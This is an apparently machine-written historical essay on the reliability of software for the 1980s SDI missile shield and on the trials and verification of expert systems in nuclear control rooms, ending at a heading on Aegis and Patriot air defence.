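*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains eight essays that Parnas submitted when he resigned from the same SDIO panel on 28 June 1985. He had worked on real-time software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to weapons research. He limited the essays to engineering questions and did not argue about the politics.

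He began with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In most machines a small change in the load causes a small change in behaviour, so engineers can test a few loads and infer what happens at the loads in between. Programs lack this continuity, and changing one digit can produce an entirely different result. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but unlike most software, they consist largely of repeated small circuits that engineers can test completely.

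Parnas then listed the features of the shield that made its software worse than most:

1. Nobody could know the targets in advance. Programmers choose recognition methods, sampling rates and noise filters on the basis of assumptions about enemy missiles, and the enemy could change the missiles or decoys on the day of battle.
2. Nobody could know which parts of the defence would still be working. Parnas had seen programs survive the loss of components only when engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought the shield met none of these conditions.
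3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use. Even minor changes to aircraft software require ground tests and then flight tests, and faults still show up in combat.
4. Nobody could repair it during the battle. The military normally relied on such repairs. Programmers travelled to Navy ships by helicopter, and the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam carried debugging notes.
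5. The program would have strict deadlines, but the amount of computing would depend on the attack, so designers could not work out the worst case.
6. It would be the largest software project ever attempted, and separate teams would keep changing its parts.

Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He meant that even if a shield worked in an attack, nobody would have had good grounds beforehand for expecting it to.

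He thought better methods would not rescue the project. Since 1977 he had been helping the Navy rebuild one of its real-time programs with the best academic techniques. The Navy had expected this to take two to four years, but the work was still going on in 1985. He also doubted that mathematical proof would help. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which nobody knew how to write for this project. The proofs that Castore later proposed have the same limit, since a controller that always reaches a decision may still reach the wrong one in an attack that nobody foresaw.

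Parnas discussed expert systems separately in his essay on artificial intelligence. He wrote that the rules builders obtain from specialists are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Builders add a rule whenever they meet a case the old rules do not cover, until nobody can predict the program's behaviour. Supporters of expert systems always cited the same success, a program that configured VAX computers, but Parnas had read that it had become a "maintenance nightmare".

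Parnas's evidence for these remarks is thin, as he cited only a paper he did not identify and unnamed programs he had examined himself. His point about the lack of experts is stronger. HASP/SIAP could draw on sonar analysts, but Parnas asked whether anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. If nobody can, a program might still do it from the physics of the objects, but it could not use experts' rules or be measured against an expert's performance.

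Herbert Lin took a similar position in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American in December 1985. According to its summary, reliable software for the defense system "may be impossible".

### The case for a looser design

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist with 30 years in the field, thought the critics were claiming too much. In *Computing for SDI*, a draft from July 1985, he replied to Parnas by name that no law of computer science rules out checking even the most complex programs (McCarthy, 1985). In a letter from about the same time, he added that opponents had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure" (McCarthy, 1985). This is a good answer to the claim that such software is impossible in principle, but Parnas's argument was about practice, and depended on the lack of a specification, a realistic test and time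 for repairs.

The panel that Parnas had left replied more fully in December 1985 and agreed with much of his case. It accepted that software of this size would contain errors and that nobody could test the whole shield short of war. It also found that most of the designs from SDIO's contractors were not feasible, because they needed excessively sophisticated software and nobody could test them adequately. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an addition that would account for less than 5 per cent of the cost. The panel still concluded that suitable software could be built with technologies that could be developed within several years, as long as SDIO designed the shield around the software.

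The panel thought the contractors had followed an earlier government study too closely. That study used an idealised model in which every sensor and weapon had all the information relevant to it, including a central file of tracks. The panel argued that a missile defence does not need this kind of consistency, unlike a bank, whose accounts are wrong if it loses one small transaction. If two satellites have conflicting data about a track, they may waste a shot, but the rest of the defence can carry on.

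The Eastport Study Group therefore proposed dividing the satellites into "battle groups" that would change as the satellites moved. Sensors that combine two views of one object would need tight coordination, but only with their neighbours. Groups would share information on midcourse targets when they could, but would not depend on it. Only the central command authority would need tight control over the whole system. The panel found that tight coordination of weapons, for example to stop two of them firing at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 per cent in certain cases. It considered this gain small compared with the problems that such coordination would cause for reliability and testing.

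The panel also argued that the looser design would make the shield easier to test. The United States trusted its nuclear missiles although it had never fired them all at once. If 20 tests of one type of missile produce 16 hits, planners can expect roughly the same proportion in war, because a fault in one missile does not normally cause another to fail. They can also fall back on other types of weapon. If the parts of the shield depended on one another as little as missiles do, engineers could test small parts and infer the performance of the whole. The panel wanted to supplement such tests with several independent simulators, and to feed simulated attacks to the satellites after deployment.

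Robert Jarrell, a defence consultant, took this reasoning further in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute. By then SDIO was considering Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would each find and ram a missile with little central guidance. Private estimates put its software at 700,000 lines, with 100,000 to 200,000 lines for the interceptors' onboard computers. Critics had spoken of 100 million lines for the shield as a whole. Jarrell pointed out that the Navy's Aegis air defence system already used about 16 million. SDIO had also destroyed a rocket in space in a 1986 experiment called Delta 180, using about a million lines of code that programmers had written in six months and that worked the first time.

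These figures weaken Parnas's premise about size more than his other premises. Delta 180 dealt with a single rocket in an experiment that SDIO had planned itself, so it provides little evidence of how the software would handle an attack that an enemy had designed to confuse it.

### What the Office of Technology Assessment found

Congress had asked for an independent view of the software, and the Office of Technology Assessment delivered a classified report in August 1987 and a public version in May 1988. The study's advisory panel included Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had written and edited much of the Eastport report, but the Office took sole responsibility for the findings.

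The Office judged that there was "a significant probability" that the shield would "suffer a catastrophic failure" in its first real battle. It gave no numerical probability, but defined "significant" as large enough to take seriously and a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance. The press overstated this finding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, the Office had concluded that the shield "likely" would fail in this way. Jarrell was right to object to such reports, but he overcorrected by calling "significant probability" a statistician's technical term.

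The Office of Technology Assessment based its judgement on experience with large systems. The US long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after long use and many corrections. The nearest military precedents differed too much from a full shield to be a good guide, and the United States had written missile defence software only for the terminal phase. The Office doubted that a full system would pass even the more realistic peacetime tests. It saw too little progress in software engineering to expect much change in the foreseeable future. SDIO officials replied that the problems were manageable and that adequate tests would be possible. They noted that the armed forces had deployed Minuteman missiles and Aegis without complete system tests.

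Jarrell complained that most critics assumed a centralised shield. His complaint does not apply to the Office's report, which considered a first phase of hundreds of largely autonomous satellites. The report acknowledges that battle management would be simpler in this phase, partly because the satellites would be so far apart that most targets would be within range of only one. But it lists the programs for running those satellites among the most challenging software tasks, and says that this phase would also carry the risk of catastrophic failure.

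### Whether the parts fail independently

The Eastport panel's inference from tested parts to an untested whole depends on how the parts fail. Suppose tests show that an interceptor works 80 per cent of the time. If 1,000 interceptors fail independently, about 800 will work in battle, almost certainly between 760 and 840. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 run the same program, which fails only in one set of conditions, and that those conditions have a one-in-five chance of arising in war. The average is still 800, but there is a one-in-five chance that none will work. If peacetime tests never create those conditions, the interceptors will pass every test.

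The Office of Technology Assessment thought software failures were more like design errors than like the random failure of a worn part, which a spare can replace. A program fails when particular inputs expose an error, and a copy of the program will fail on the same inputs. The usual reliability formulas therefore do not apply, because they assume random and independent failures.

Loose coordination gives a failure in one satellite fewer ways to spread, but it cannot protect against an error that all the satellites share. The panel recommended redundancy and cross-checking, and it valued diversity in the offensive forces. SDIO could have applied diversity to software by having separate teams write different programs for the same job, at considerable cost. If the Brilliant Pebbles interceptors had all carried the same program, they would have shared its errors despite their decentralised communications.

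Both sides used the space shuttle as evidence. Its four main flight computers ran identical software and compared results, while a fifth ran a different program as a backup. Parnas and the Office both cited an early launch attempt that had failed because of a software fault. The Eastport panel replied that such errors had delayed launches but had never affected the critical code for ascent and descent. The panel's evidence shows that careful teams can keep errors out of the most important code. But a missile shield would have to work whenever an attack came, without the chance NASA had to postpone a launch and correct a fault.

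### Whether simulation can stand in for war

Defenders of the project expected simulation to make up for the lack of a real test. Jarrell observed that a program cannot distinguish a simulator's inputs from those of a real attack. McCarthy thought engineers could simulate battles more complex and stressful than a real one. Engineers can also repeat a simulated battle thousands of times, insert faults and correct what goes wrong, which they could not do in a war.

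Testers cannot try every case. The Office quoted an estimate that a complete test of addition on an eight-digit calculator, at one trial a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. Testers can instead draw cases at random. If a program passes 3,000 random tests in a row, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, because a program with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. This holds only if the simulated attacks resemble the real one. If the enemy uses a decoy that nobody has thought of, passing 3,000 tests against other decoys, or against harsher versions of known attacks, does not give that assurance.

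For this reason the Office doubted that anyone could validate the simulators. It could not see where engineers would get real data on mass launches, on the effects of many nuclear explosions on sensors, or on the enemy's choice of countermeasures. Jarrell wrote that physical experiments would verify the simulations, but an experiment can measure only what its designers thought to include. The developers of Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, had tested it against one or two real missiles at a time.

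The work was still at an early stage in 1988, the year of the Office's finding. *On the Design of ISI's Initial Prototype SDI Architecture Simulator* (Mizell, Tung and colleagues, 1988) described a working prototype of about 6,000 lines that left out most of the conditions at issue in the dispute. Its missiles climbed at 45 degrees, flew level and descended at 45 degrees. Its sensors never mistook a decoy for a warhead, and any satellite could communicate directly with any other. Mizell and colleagues built it to learn how to structure such software, and expected others to supply realistic components, so its simplicity does not show that better simulators were impossible.

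Jarrell accused the critics of a double standard, since nobody had tested the offensive nuclear forces in war either. The Office conceded the comparison, but there are two important differences. A shield has to recognise targets that the enemy has disguised, while a missile aimed at a fixed silo does not. Deterrence also works if only some of the missiles get through, whereas Reagan's aim required the shield to stop nearly all of them. SDIO's more modest aim for its first phase was to make Soviet planners less sure of the result of an attack, and the Office thought the risk of a software failure might be acceptable for that purpose. How confident a shield's owner needs to be in it therefore depends on what the owner would give up in the belief that it works.

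In 1993 the government renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. The United States never deployed the space-based shield, so no battle tested either side's prediction. Some of Parnas's premises are now dated, because computers are much faster, programmers manage larger systems, and there is more experience with smaller missile defences. Three premises do not depend on the technology of 1985. If the first realistic trial of a system is its first use, tests can support confidence only for conditions that the testers foresaw. If an opponent chooses the conditions, he can look for those that the testers missed. If the event is over in minutes, operators cannot correct a fault and try again. All three apply to later shields such as the Golden Dome programme. A civilian system may meet the first and third without the second, because no opponent chooses the conditions of an accident.

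### Who would have released the weapons

Both sides expected computers to run most of the battle. Parnas thought people would have little chance to intervene once it began. The Office described a first-phase shield in which people would set the alert level and decide whether to activate the system, and computers would then choose which weapons to use, when, and against which targets.

Jarrell insisted that people would remain in control. He wrote that the Pentagon required a "man in the loop", so the system could not open fire until a human commander authorised it, and the commander could also shut it down. This would put a human in the loop only for the decision to begin the battle. For every shot after that, the commander would be on the loop at most, able to stop the system but with no time to review the targets. The first decision would also have been hurried, because the boost phase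 lasts only four or five minutes, and detecting the launch and informing the commander would have used up part of that.

The Eastport panel reserved the highest decisions for the central command authority. It noted that early warning from the shield's sensors need not trigger an automatic response, and could give leaders more time to decide about their own nuclear missiles. It also suggested that a purely defensive force might not need as much human control as an offensive one. Jarrell's reason for this view was that interceptors fired by mistake would burn up in the atmosphere, and lasers in space would do little damage on the ground. But the Office pointed out that most of the proposed weapons could also attack satellites, so an accidental activation could have destroyed Soviet spacecraft in the middle of a crisis.

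None of these documents describes an experiment with commanders. After a workshop with SDIO's researchers and contractors in November 1987, Balko and colleagues reported that speakers had repeatedly emphasised the operator's central position, but that the operator's role in the system was still "inadequately explored". Nobody had a model of human performance that designers could combine with their models of the machines. Balko and colleagues recommended measuring how well people decide when information is late and uncertain, and suggested that SDIO use its planned National Test Bed to try out different roles for operators.

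## Expert systems in nuclear control rooms and how they were verified, 1979 to 2000

In a reactor accident, operators can face a combination of faults that they do not recognise. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Pressure in the reactor was falling, but a gauge showed a high water level. The operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

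The crew had plenty of data but misdiagnosed the problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (2000) explains that the nuclear industry responded by changing its emergency procedures. The new "symptom-based" procedures start from readings such as pressure and water level. They set out how to restore safety functions, such as cooling the core, without requiring the crew to identify the cause first.

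These procedures were awkward to use on paper. A crew might have to follow several at once, jump between them and remember where it had stopped in each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, which Converse of North Carolina State University wrote in 1995, lists operators' complaints that the right procedure was hard to find and that pages taken out of the manual got mixed up or lost. About 69 per cent of event reports in the United States cited problems with procedures as a contributing factor. The procedures were an obvious candidate for an expert system because many steps in an emergency procedure already resemble an expert system's rules, for example "if the pressure is above this value, go to that step".

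### REALM and EOPTS

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American electricity companies, began a programme in 1983 to show what artificial intelligence could do for power plants. In the late 1980s, Uhrig of Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the programme's first products in *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Enhance the Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*.

One of them, the Reactor Emergency Action Level Monitor (REALM), helped plant staff judge how serious an emergency was. American plants must classify each emergency as an unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency or a general emergency, and each level requires the owner to take specific actions. Staff had to apply about 20 pages of official guidance quickly, sometimes before they knew what was happening, with some readings missing or in conflict. *Implementation of an on-line expert system in a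 nuclear power plant* (1991) points out that classification also distracted the operators from running the plant.

REALM compared the symptoms with the events that can occur in a nuclear plant, identified a probable cause and recommended an emergency level, with its reasons. It then listed the further events that would raise the level and the steps needed to lower it, which Uhrig calls a "vulnerability analysis". The staff still had to declare the emergency and respond to it. The owner of the Indian Point 2 plant near New York ran REALM alongside the normal procedures in two emergency drills. Uhrig writes that it performed well, but gives no figures. In 1990, engineers from the owner and the software company were working to put it on line. REALM counts here as a prototype because there is no published evidence of regular service.

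The Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS) helped operators follow emergency procedures. Uhrig describes an early version with about 250 rules, which the computer could evaluate in less than a second. A later version for boiling water reactors had 601 rules and took in 380 readings every 8 seconds, according to EPRI. The program compared the readings with the conditions in the rules, suggested which procedures to use and kept track of the steps that the operators had taken. Operators did not have to type anything in, and they could ask for the reasons behind any conclusion. The screen stayed blank until a reading met the entry condition for an emergency procedure. EOPTS was an advisory system. The shift supervisor read its advice and gave the orders, and other operators worked the ordinary controls.

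Uhrig lists about ten more expert systems, but reports only one, GenAID, as an effective tool in operation. It monitored electrical generators in Texas, rather than reactors, over telephone lines from a diagnostic centre in Florida, and recommended repairs. Another program, TRIBES, worked out why the automatic protection system had shut a reactor down, but had no part in the shutdown. Few expert systems were in use in nuclear plants at the time. Uhrig suspected that owners did not want to put the systems through a regulatory review until they were sure of the benefits. He expected regulators to worry about whether rules could capture the finer points of an expert's judgement, and about programs that could not recognise a case outside their field.

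### The trial at Kuosheng

EOPTS had a more thorough test than REALM. *Testing an expert system* (Spurgin, Orvis and colleagues, 1988) set out a plan to measure how control room crews responded to simulated accidents with and without EOPTS. The tests used professional operators and the training simulator of the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan. In the first phase, three crews used EOPTS and three used paper flowcharts in four accident scenarios. The second phase had six crews in each group.

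The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later reviewed the results. Crews with EOPTS had the faster median time in 16 of the 18 responses analysed, and the overall time fell by about 75 per cent. Crews with flowcharts made about twice as many errors, and 65 per cent went uncorrected, against 27 per cent with EOPTS. If those percentages are shares of each group's own errors, the flowchart crews left nearly five times as many errors uncorrected. Flowchart crews' errors came most often from misreading a procedure, while EOPTS crews' errors came most often from communication between the supervisor and the operators at the controls.

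For one scenario, a loss of coolant, the researchers also reported physical conditions in the simulated plant. The water level was below the top of the fuel for an average of 92.5 seconds with EOPTS and 325 seconds with flowcharts. Hydrogen, which can explode, reached an average peak of 5.9 per cent of the containment atmosphere around the reactor with EOPTS and 8.8 per cent with flowcharts. These physical results are stronger evidence than the error counts, because the trial counted any departure from the path that EOPTS specified as an error, so a flowchart crew that reached a safe state by another route would have scored badly. The researchers had also told the EOPTS crews to follow the program exactly, but gave the flowchart crews no equivalent instruction.

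Inexperience may explain part of the difference. The operators had little practice with either form of the procedures, and the flowchart crews improved considerably between the two phases. One flowchart crew studied the flowcharts beforehand, displayed the important readings on the plant computer and responded about as fast as the EOPTS crews. The trial shows that EOPTS helped crews who did not know the procedures well, but not how much it would have helped crews who did.

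Kuosheng introduced EOPTS on the simulator in stages. Instructors used it to track what trainees did, and crews used it to study how to respond to accidents and, later, during simulated accidents. The work also exposed several errors in the paper procedures. EPRI called the program a useful training tool, but the published accounts do not show that a crew ever relied on it in a working control room.

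### A better-controlled trial with COPMA-II

Converse's trial in North Carolina avoided some of these problems by having the same people use both kinds of procedure. It tested COPMA-II, a computerised procedure manual from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research centre in Norway. COPMA-II was simpler than an expert system. It displayed written instructions beside a flowchart, marked completed steps and could warn operators when a chosen reading passed a limit.

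Sixteen licensed operators with 7 to 18 years of experience worked in teams of two. They ran a one-ninth scale model of a pressurised water reactor, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel and freon in place of water. Each team changed the reactor's power several times with paper and with COPMA-II. The team then dealt with two accidents, a small coolant leak and a broken tube in a steam generator, using paper for one and the computer for the other. Converse varied the order between teams so that practice would not favour either method.

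In normal operation, operators were equally fast and accurate with COPMA-II and paper procedures. In the accidents, they made about half as many errors with COPMA-II but took longer to begin their response. Completion time did not differ significantly, and neither method consistently reduced reported mental workload. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, the advantage in accuracy came from the coolant leak, in which teams using paper had four times the error rate. Error rates in the tube rupture did not differ significantly. Each team used only one method for each accident, so the result for the leak compares four teams with four others.

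The definition of an error is again a weakness. Converse counted any deviation from the shortest correct sequence of steps as an error. Several operators remarked that COPMA-II did not let them skip ahead as they could on paper, so some of the errors recorded with paper procedures may have been harmless looks at the next page. Converse argued that accuracy matters more than a quick start in an emergency, which is usually true, but the argument is weaker if some of the errors were harmless.

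An earlier trial of the first COPMA, with 14 operators at Halden, had found no benefit. Operators took longer to reach the right procedure than with paper procedures and made slightly more errors, though the difference in errors was not significant. One explanation for the delay was that they were double-checking the program because they did not yet trust it.

By 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had judged that computerised procedures could help operators work faster and with less effort, and might reduce errors. But it found only two trials, those of EOPTS and COPMA-II, with enough published detail to assess, and both had methodological weaknesses. Neither measured how well operators understood the overall state of the plant.

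Displays of written procedures did reach control rooms. The French utility EDF computerised all the procedures for its N4 reactors. According to the trade publication NS Energy, Beznau in Switzerland was the first plant to fully implement Compro, a Westinghouse system that shows the text of the emergency procedures with the relevant readings.

### When the advice is wrong

Operators are supposed to catch an advisory system's mistakes. In a 1988 evaluation of computerised procedures for a cooling system, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites, Blackman and Nelson found that operators tended to believe the computer even when it was wrong. When the computer also chose the procedure, operators said they thought less and acted as "switch-turners". Some kept trying to carry out a recommendation after an equipment failure had made it impossible. Researchers call this tendency to accept a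 machine's output without enough checking *automation bias*.

In simulator tests in France, operators found it hard to disagree with detailed instructions on a screen, and the page-by-page display made it difficult to see how the program had reached its present step. The program's information about the plant could also be wrong. If nobody had entered that a pump was out of service, the program might continue to treat the pump as available. EDF corrected these problems before the final version.

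Roth and O'Hara's study of one plant with a modernised control room was more encouraging. They watched crews in their first training with a new procedure system. The system sometimes led a crew to the wrong step, because a condition such as "if pressure is decreasing" needs more judgement than a simple calculation provides. The crews mostly noticed and recovered quickly, though the exercises were fairly simple. The crews had also all learned with paper procedures, where they had to work out the purpose of each step, and Roth and O'Hara questioned whether crews without that training would do as well.

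A crew that follows the program blindly also loses its ability to deal with what the program leaves out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysed 38 cases of crews handling simulated emergencies at two plants. In a number of them, crews dealt with situations the procedures did not fully cover by working out for themselves what was happening. EPRI's requirements for new reactors accordingly made the operator the final authority. The software could check an operator's decision and record any disagreement, but could not overrule it. This arrangement depends on the operator's readiness to doubt the program, so engineers also had to find as many of its mistakes as they could before it reached the control room.

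### The guidelines of 1995

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and EPRI jointly paid for a method of checking expert systems in nuclear plants. Miller, Hayes and Mirsky (1995), of the engineering contractor SAIC, published the results in several volumes as *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software*. An earlier EPRI report, *Verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear power plant applications*, had found that significant progress had already made such a method possible.

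SAIC's user's manual contains 16 packages of guidelines and 11 sets of step-by-step procedures. An engineer chooses among them according to the class of system, the stage of development and the part of the system to be checked. The part matters because engineers can test the inference engine much like any other program, and may already know its faults if it has been used on earlier projects, whereas the rules are new each time. *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications*, an account of the project's plans, named the certification of the rules and facts as the major concern. EPRI's own check of EOPTS found problems in both the rules and the program that ran them.

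Sorting systems into classes lets engineers spend the most effort where a mistake would do the most harm. MOVES, another program on Uhrig's list, helped one plant plan maintenance for 117 safety-related valves, and engineers could review its plans before work began. A mistake in EOPTS could send a crew to the wrong procedure during an accident, so it warrants more rigorous testing than MOVES, even though both programs consist of rules. A separate report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similar approach to other critical software, reviewing ways to classify systems and errors before recommending checks.

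The project distinguished between static tests, which examine a program without running it, and tests that run it on example cases. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the project's survey of methods for expert systems found only four static methods that were missing from its review of methods for conventional software. Most of the techniques in the final manual suit both expert systems and conventional software. This qualifies Castore's view that the usual tests do not fit most knowledge-based programs, since they still apply to much of an expert system, though testers need additional techniques for the rules.

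### Four rules with three faults

A small made-up example shows what a static check of rules can find. The program advises a crew from two readings, water level and pressure:

- Rule 1: if the level is low, advise starting the injection pump.
- Rule 2: if the pressure is high, advise stopping the injection pump.
- Rule 3: if there may be a leak, treat the level gauge as unreliable.
- Rule 4: if the level gauge is unreliable, there may be a leak.

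Each rule looks reasonable by itself. The table gives the pump advice for every combination of readings.

| | Pressure low | Pressure normal | Pressure high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level low** | Start (rule 1) | Start (rule 1) | Start (rule 1) and stop (rule 2) |
| **Level normal or high** | No rule applies | No rule applies | Stop (rule 2) |

A *consistency check* finds the contradiction. It searches each pair of rules with incompatible conclusions for a case that meets the conditions of both. Rules 1 and 2 conflict when the level is low and the pressure is high. A reactor specialist then has to decide which rule should take precedence, and the answer may depend on how high the pressure is.

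A *completeness check* goes through the combinations and marks those that no rule covers. The builders may have left the cell for normal pressure empty on purpose. The lack of a rule for low pressure with a normal or high level is a serious omission, because these readings misled the crew at Three Mile Island.

A *circularity check* finds the loop. It draws an arrow from each rule's condition to its conclusion and looks for a path that returns to its starting point. Rule 3 leads from a leak to an unreliable gauge, and rule 4 leads back. The loop's effect depends on the inference engine. Some engines work backwards from a possible conclusion to the evidence for it. To establish a leak, such an engine would look for an unreliable gauge, and to establish that, it would look for a leak. It would repeat these two steps without end unless it kept a list of the conclusions it had already tried to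 establish. An engine that works forwards would never fire either rule from the readings alone. If an operator typed in a suspected leak, however, each rule would supply the other's condition, and the program might still report a leak after the operator withdrew the suspicion.

Changing rule 4 to "if the pressure is low and the level is not low, there may be a leak" repairs two of the faults, because it breaks the circle and fills the empty cell. The program would then warn the crew of a possible leak and tell them not to trust the gauge. The builders should repeat all the checks after such a change, because a new rule can clash with old ones.

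Comparing rules in pairs is practical for a large set of rules, but listing every combination of readings is not. The 601 rules in EOPTS make 180,300 pairs, which a computer can compare easily. Even if each of the system's 380 readings had only two possible values, there would be more than 10¹¹⁴ combinations. A completeness check on a real system therefore has to divide the rules into groups that use the same few readings, and it can miss a gap that involves readings from different groups. It also covers only the readings that the builders included. If they had left pressure out of the example, the dangerous cell would not have appeared in the table.

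None of these checks can find a rule that is consistent with the others but wrong about the plant. If a specialist gives the wrong value for low pressure, the table still shows no inconsistency. To find such mistakes, testers run the program on accident scenarios and compare its advice with the correct advice. SAIC sorted these scenarios into five categories, called PLANT, TEST, BASICS, CODE and LICENSING, and tried its method of choosing scenarios on two expert systems from electricity companies. A sixth category, REGRESSION, contains trusted scenarios from the other five that testers can repeat after a modification.

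The project also suggested generating scenarios directly from the rules, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This is an easy way to make sure that the tests use every rule, but a poor way to find a missing rule. The four rules above mention a low level and a high pressure, so scenarios built from them would include those conditions but not low pressure. Testers therefore also need scenarios from people who have studied the plant and its past accidents.

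### What goes wrong when modules share a board

The rules inside a blackboard system's modules need all these checks. The order in which the modules run can also cause a wrong answer, even when every module is correct.

Suppose one module looks for leaks and another checks whether the instruments are working. A pressure gauge fails and shows a sharp drop. If the instrument module runs first, it marks the gauge as faulty, and the leak module ignores the reading. If the leak module runs first on the same data, it writes "leak" on the board, and other modules begin to plan a response. The system may correct itself later, but it may not if no module has the job of withdrawing conclusions that relied on the faulty gauge. Ten modules ready at the same moment can run in about 3.6 million different orders, so testers cannot try them all.

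A different fault can occur when modules run at the same time on several processors. Suppose the board shows 100 tonnes of water in reserve. The spray module sets aside 30 tonnes, and the injection module sets aside 20. If both read 100 before either writes, one writes 70 and the other writes 80. The second write replaces the first, so the crew sees 70 or 80 tonnes when only 50 remain. The classic blackboard avoids this fault because its control component runs one module at a time.

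A blackboard system improves its answer step by step, and a crew may have to act before it has finished. Silverman, Chang and Feggos (1989) expected a blackboard to offer its best answer at any moment in *Blackboard System Generator (BSG)*, which describes a toolkit for building such systems. They wrote that the answers would "obviously" become more correct over time. This is likely over a long run, but any single step can make the answer worse. In the example of the failed gauge, "leak" may be the leading explanation when the crew has to decide. Silverman and colleagues also conceded that their rules for choosing the next step aimed for reasonably good solutions and did not guarantee the best overall one.

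Timing can cause trouble even in a system without a blackboard. At Kuosheng, one supervisor using EOPTS told the operators to start the automatic depressurisation system, saw no change on the screen and repeated the order. The operators had already started it, but the display had not yet updated.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for faults that depend on the order in which modules run is a fixed schedule. The system takes a snapshot of the readings, runs every module in the same sequence and then takes another snapshot. If the snapshot and the entries already on the blackboard are the same, the results will be the same, provided that the modules don't use random numbers or clocks. Engineers can also work out whether the system will meet its deadlines. For example, five modules that each need at most one second will finish within 5 seconds, well inside an 8-second cycle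 like that of EOPTS.

On a fixed schedule, a blackboard system can no longer run whichever module is most useful at the moment. This would have mattered little for the Canadian frigate tracker, which already followed a short fixed sequence, but a diagnostic system might waste most of each cycle on modules that have nothing to add. The advice may also take up to 13 seconds to reflect a reading that changes just after a snapshot, with 8 seconds until the next snapshot and 5 seconds of computing. This maximum delay cannot be calculated if nobody can put an upper limit on how long a module takes.

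Designers can prevent conflicts between modules that write at the same time by restricting which ones may write. If only one module may change the water reserve, the spray and injection modules have to send it their requests, and it subtracts 30 and then 20. Silverman and colleagues' toolkit recorded which modules could write, read or change each entry, and a developer could look up which modules would post an item and which would react to it. The toolkit also passed these dependencies to the control component, which used them to set the order of work. When two modules reach different answers, the board can store both as alternatives, so that neither overwrites the other.

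Write permission keeps an entry from being lost, but the entry can still be wrong or out of date. The injection module may still base its plan on the figure of 100 tonnes that it read just before the owner changed it. Modules may also have to queue for the same entry. In *Design and Analysis Techniques for Concurrent Blackboard Systems*, a dissertation based on work at NASA, McManus (1992) named this competition for access and the single central control component as two reasons why earlier attempts to run modules in parallel had limited success.

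McManus also blamed the lack of design tools. Developers made choices by guesswork and often lacked the resources to revise a poor design after building it. He therefore wrote tools that analyse a design before anyone writes the modules. One measures how far the outputs of two modules overlap, which shows where they might write to the same entry. It also measures how far one module's output feeds another's input. A simulation then estimates the whole system's performance. McManus compared its predictions with the measured running times of working programs, including Paladin, which chose tactical manoeuvres for aircraft.

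A simulation of the control component can replay thousands of sequences of events and show which lead to long delays or different answers. It covers only the sequences its users generate, so it may miss a rare coincidence of timing. McManus checked agreement on running times, which doesn't show that the advice would be right. The proofs Castore proposed would cover more than a simulation, but only for statements that someone can express and prove.

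The last remedy leaves the blackboard unchanged and adds a small, separate program that only checks each recommendation against a few limits, for example that nobody should stop the injection pump while the water level is low. Such a program may be short enough for engineers to examine completely, which nobody can do with a large blackboard. Reactors already have automatic protection systems that work on a similar principle, shutting the reactor down at fixed limits whatever an adviser recommends.

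How much a checker helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the blackboard. If the blackboard gives dangerous advice in one case out of 100, and the checker misses one in ten of those cases, dangerous advice gets through in one case in 1,000. But if the dangerous advice comes from a faulty level gauge that the checker also reads, the checker may miss nearly all of those cases. The checker also tests only for the limits that its builders thought of. And when it rejects a recommendation, the crew is left without advice, perhaps when doing nothing is the worst choice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended that plants with computerised procedures keep a paper set that closely resembles the on-screen version, so that a crew can switch to it quickly.

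### Standards for computerised procedures

The 1995 guidelines are advice for engineers, and no standard applies specifically to blackboard systems in control rooms. The closest is the IEEE's standard for computerised operating procedure systems. *Review of the IEEE Standard for Computerized Operating Procedure Systems* supported its consideration for use by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. More general standards cover the software itself. IEEE 1012 covers verification and validation, and bases the amount of checking on the consequences of a failure. The international standard IEC 60880 covers software that performs the most important safety functions in a nuclear plant. An adviser like EOPTS would normally fall outside IEC 60880 because it doesn't operate any equipment, although the trials with wrong advice suggest that an adviser can still affect the reactor.

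## Operators and automatic air defence in combat, 1988 to 2005

Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system, and Patriot, the US Army's mobile one, launch missiles, whereas the expert systems in nuclear control rooms could only advise their users. By 2005 official inquiries had examined three engagements in which Aegis or Patriot shot down a civilian or friendly aircraft, and one attack in which a Patriot battery never fired. In both systems, computers track what the radar detects and apply preset rules to the tracks, and a crew either makes the remaining decisions or supervises the computers as they make them. Published descriptions of the two systems mention no control component, so there is no good reason to call either one a blackboard system, just as there is none for the area air defence planner that the Navy tried at sea.

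### What the crew decides

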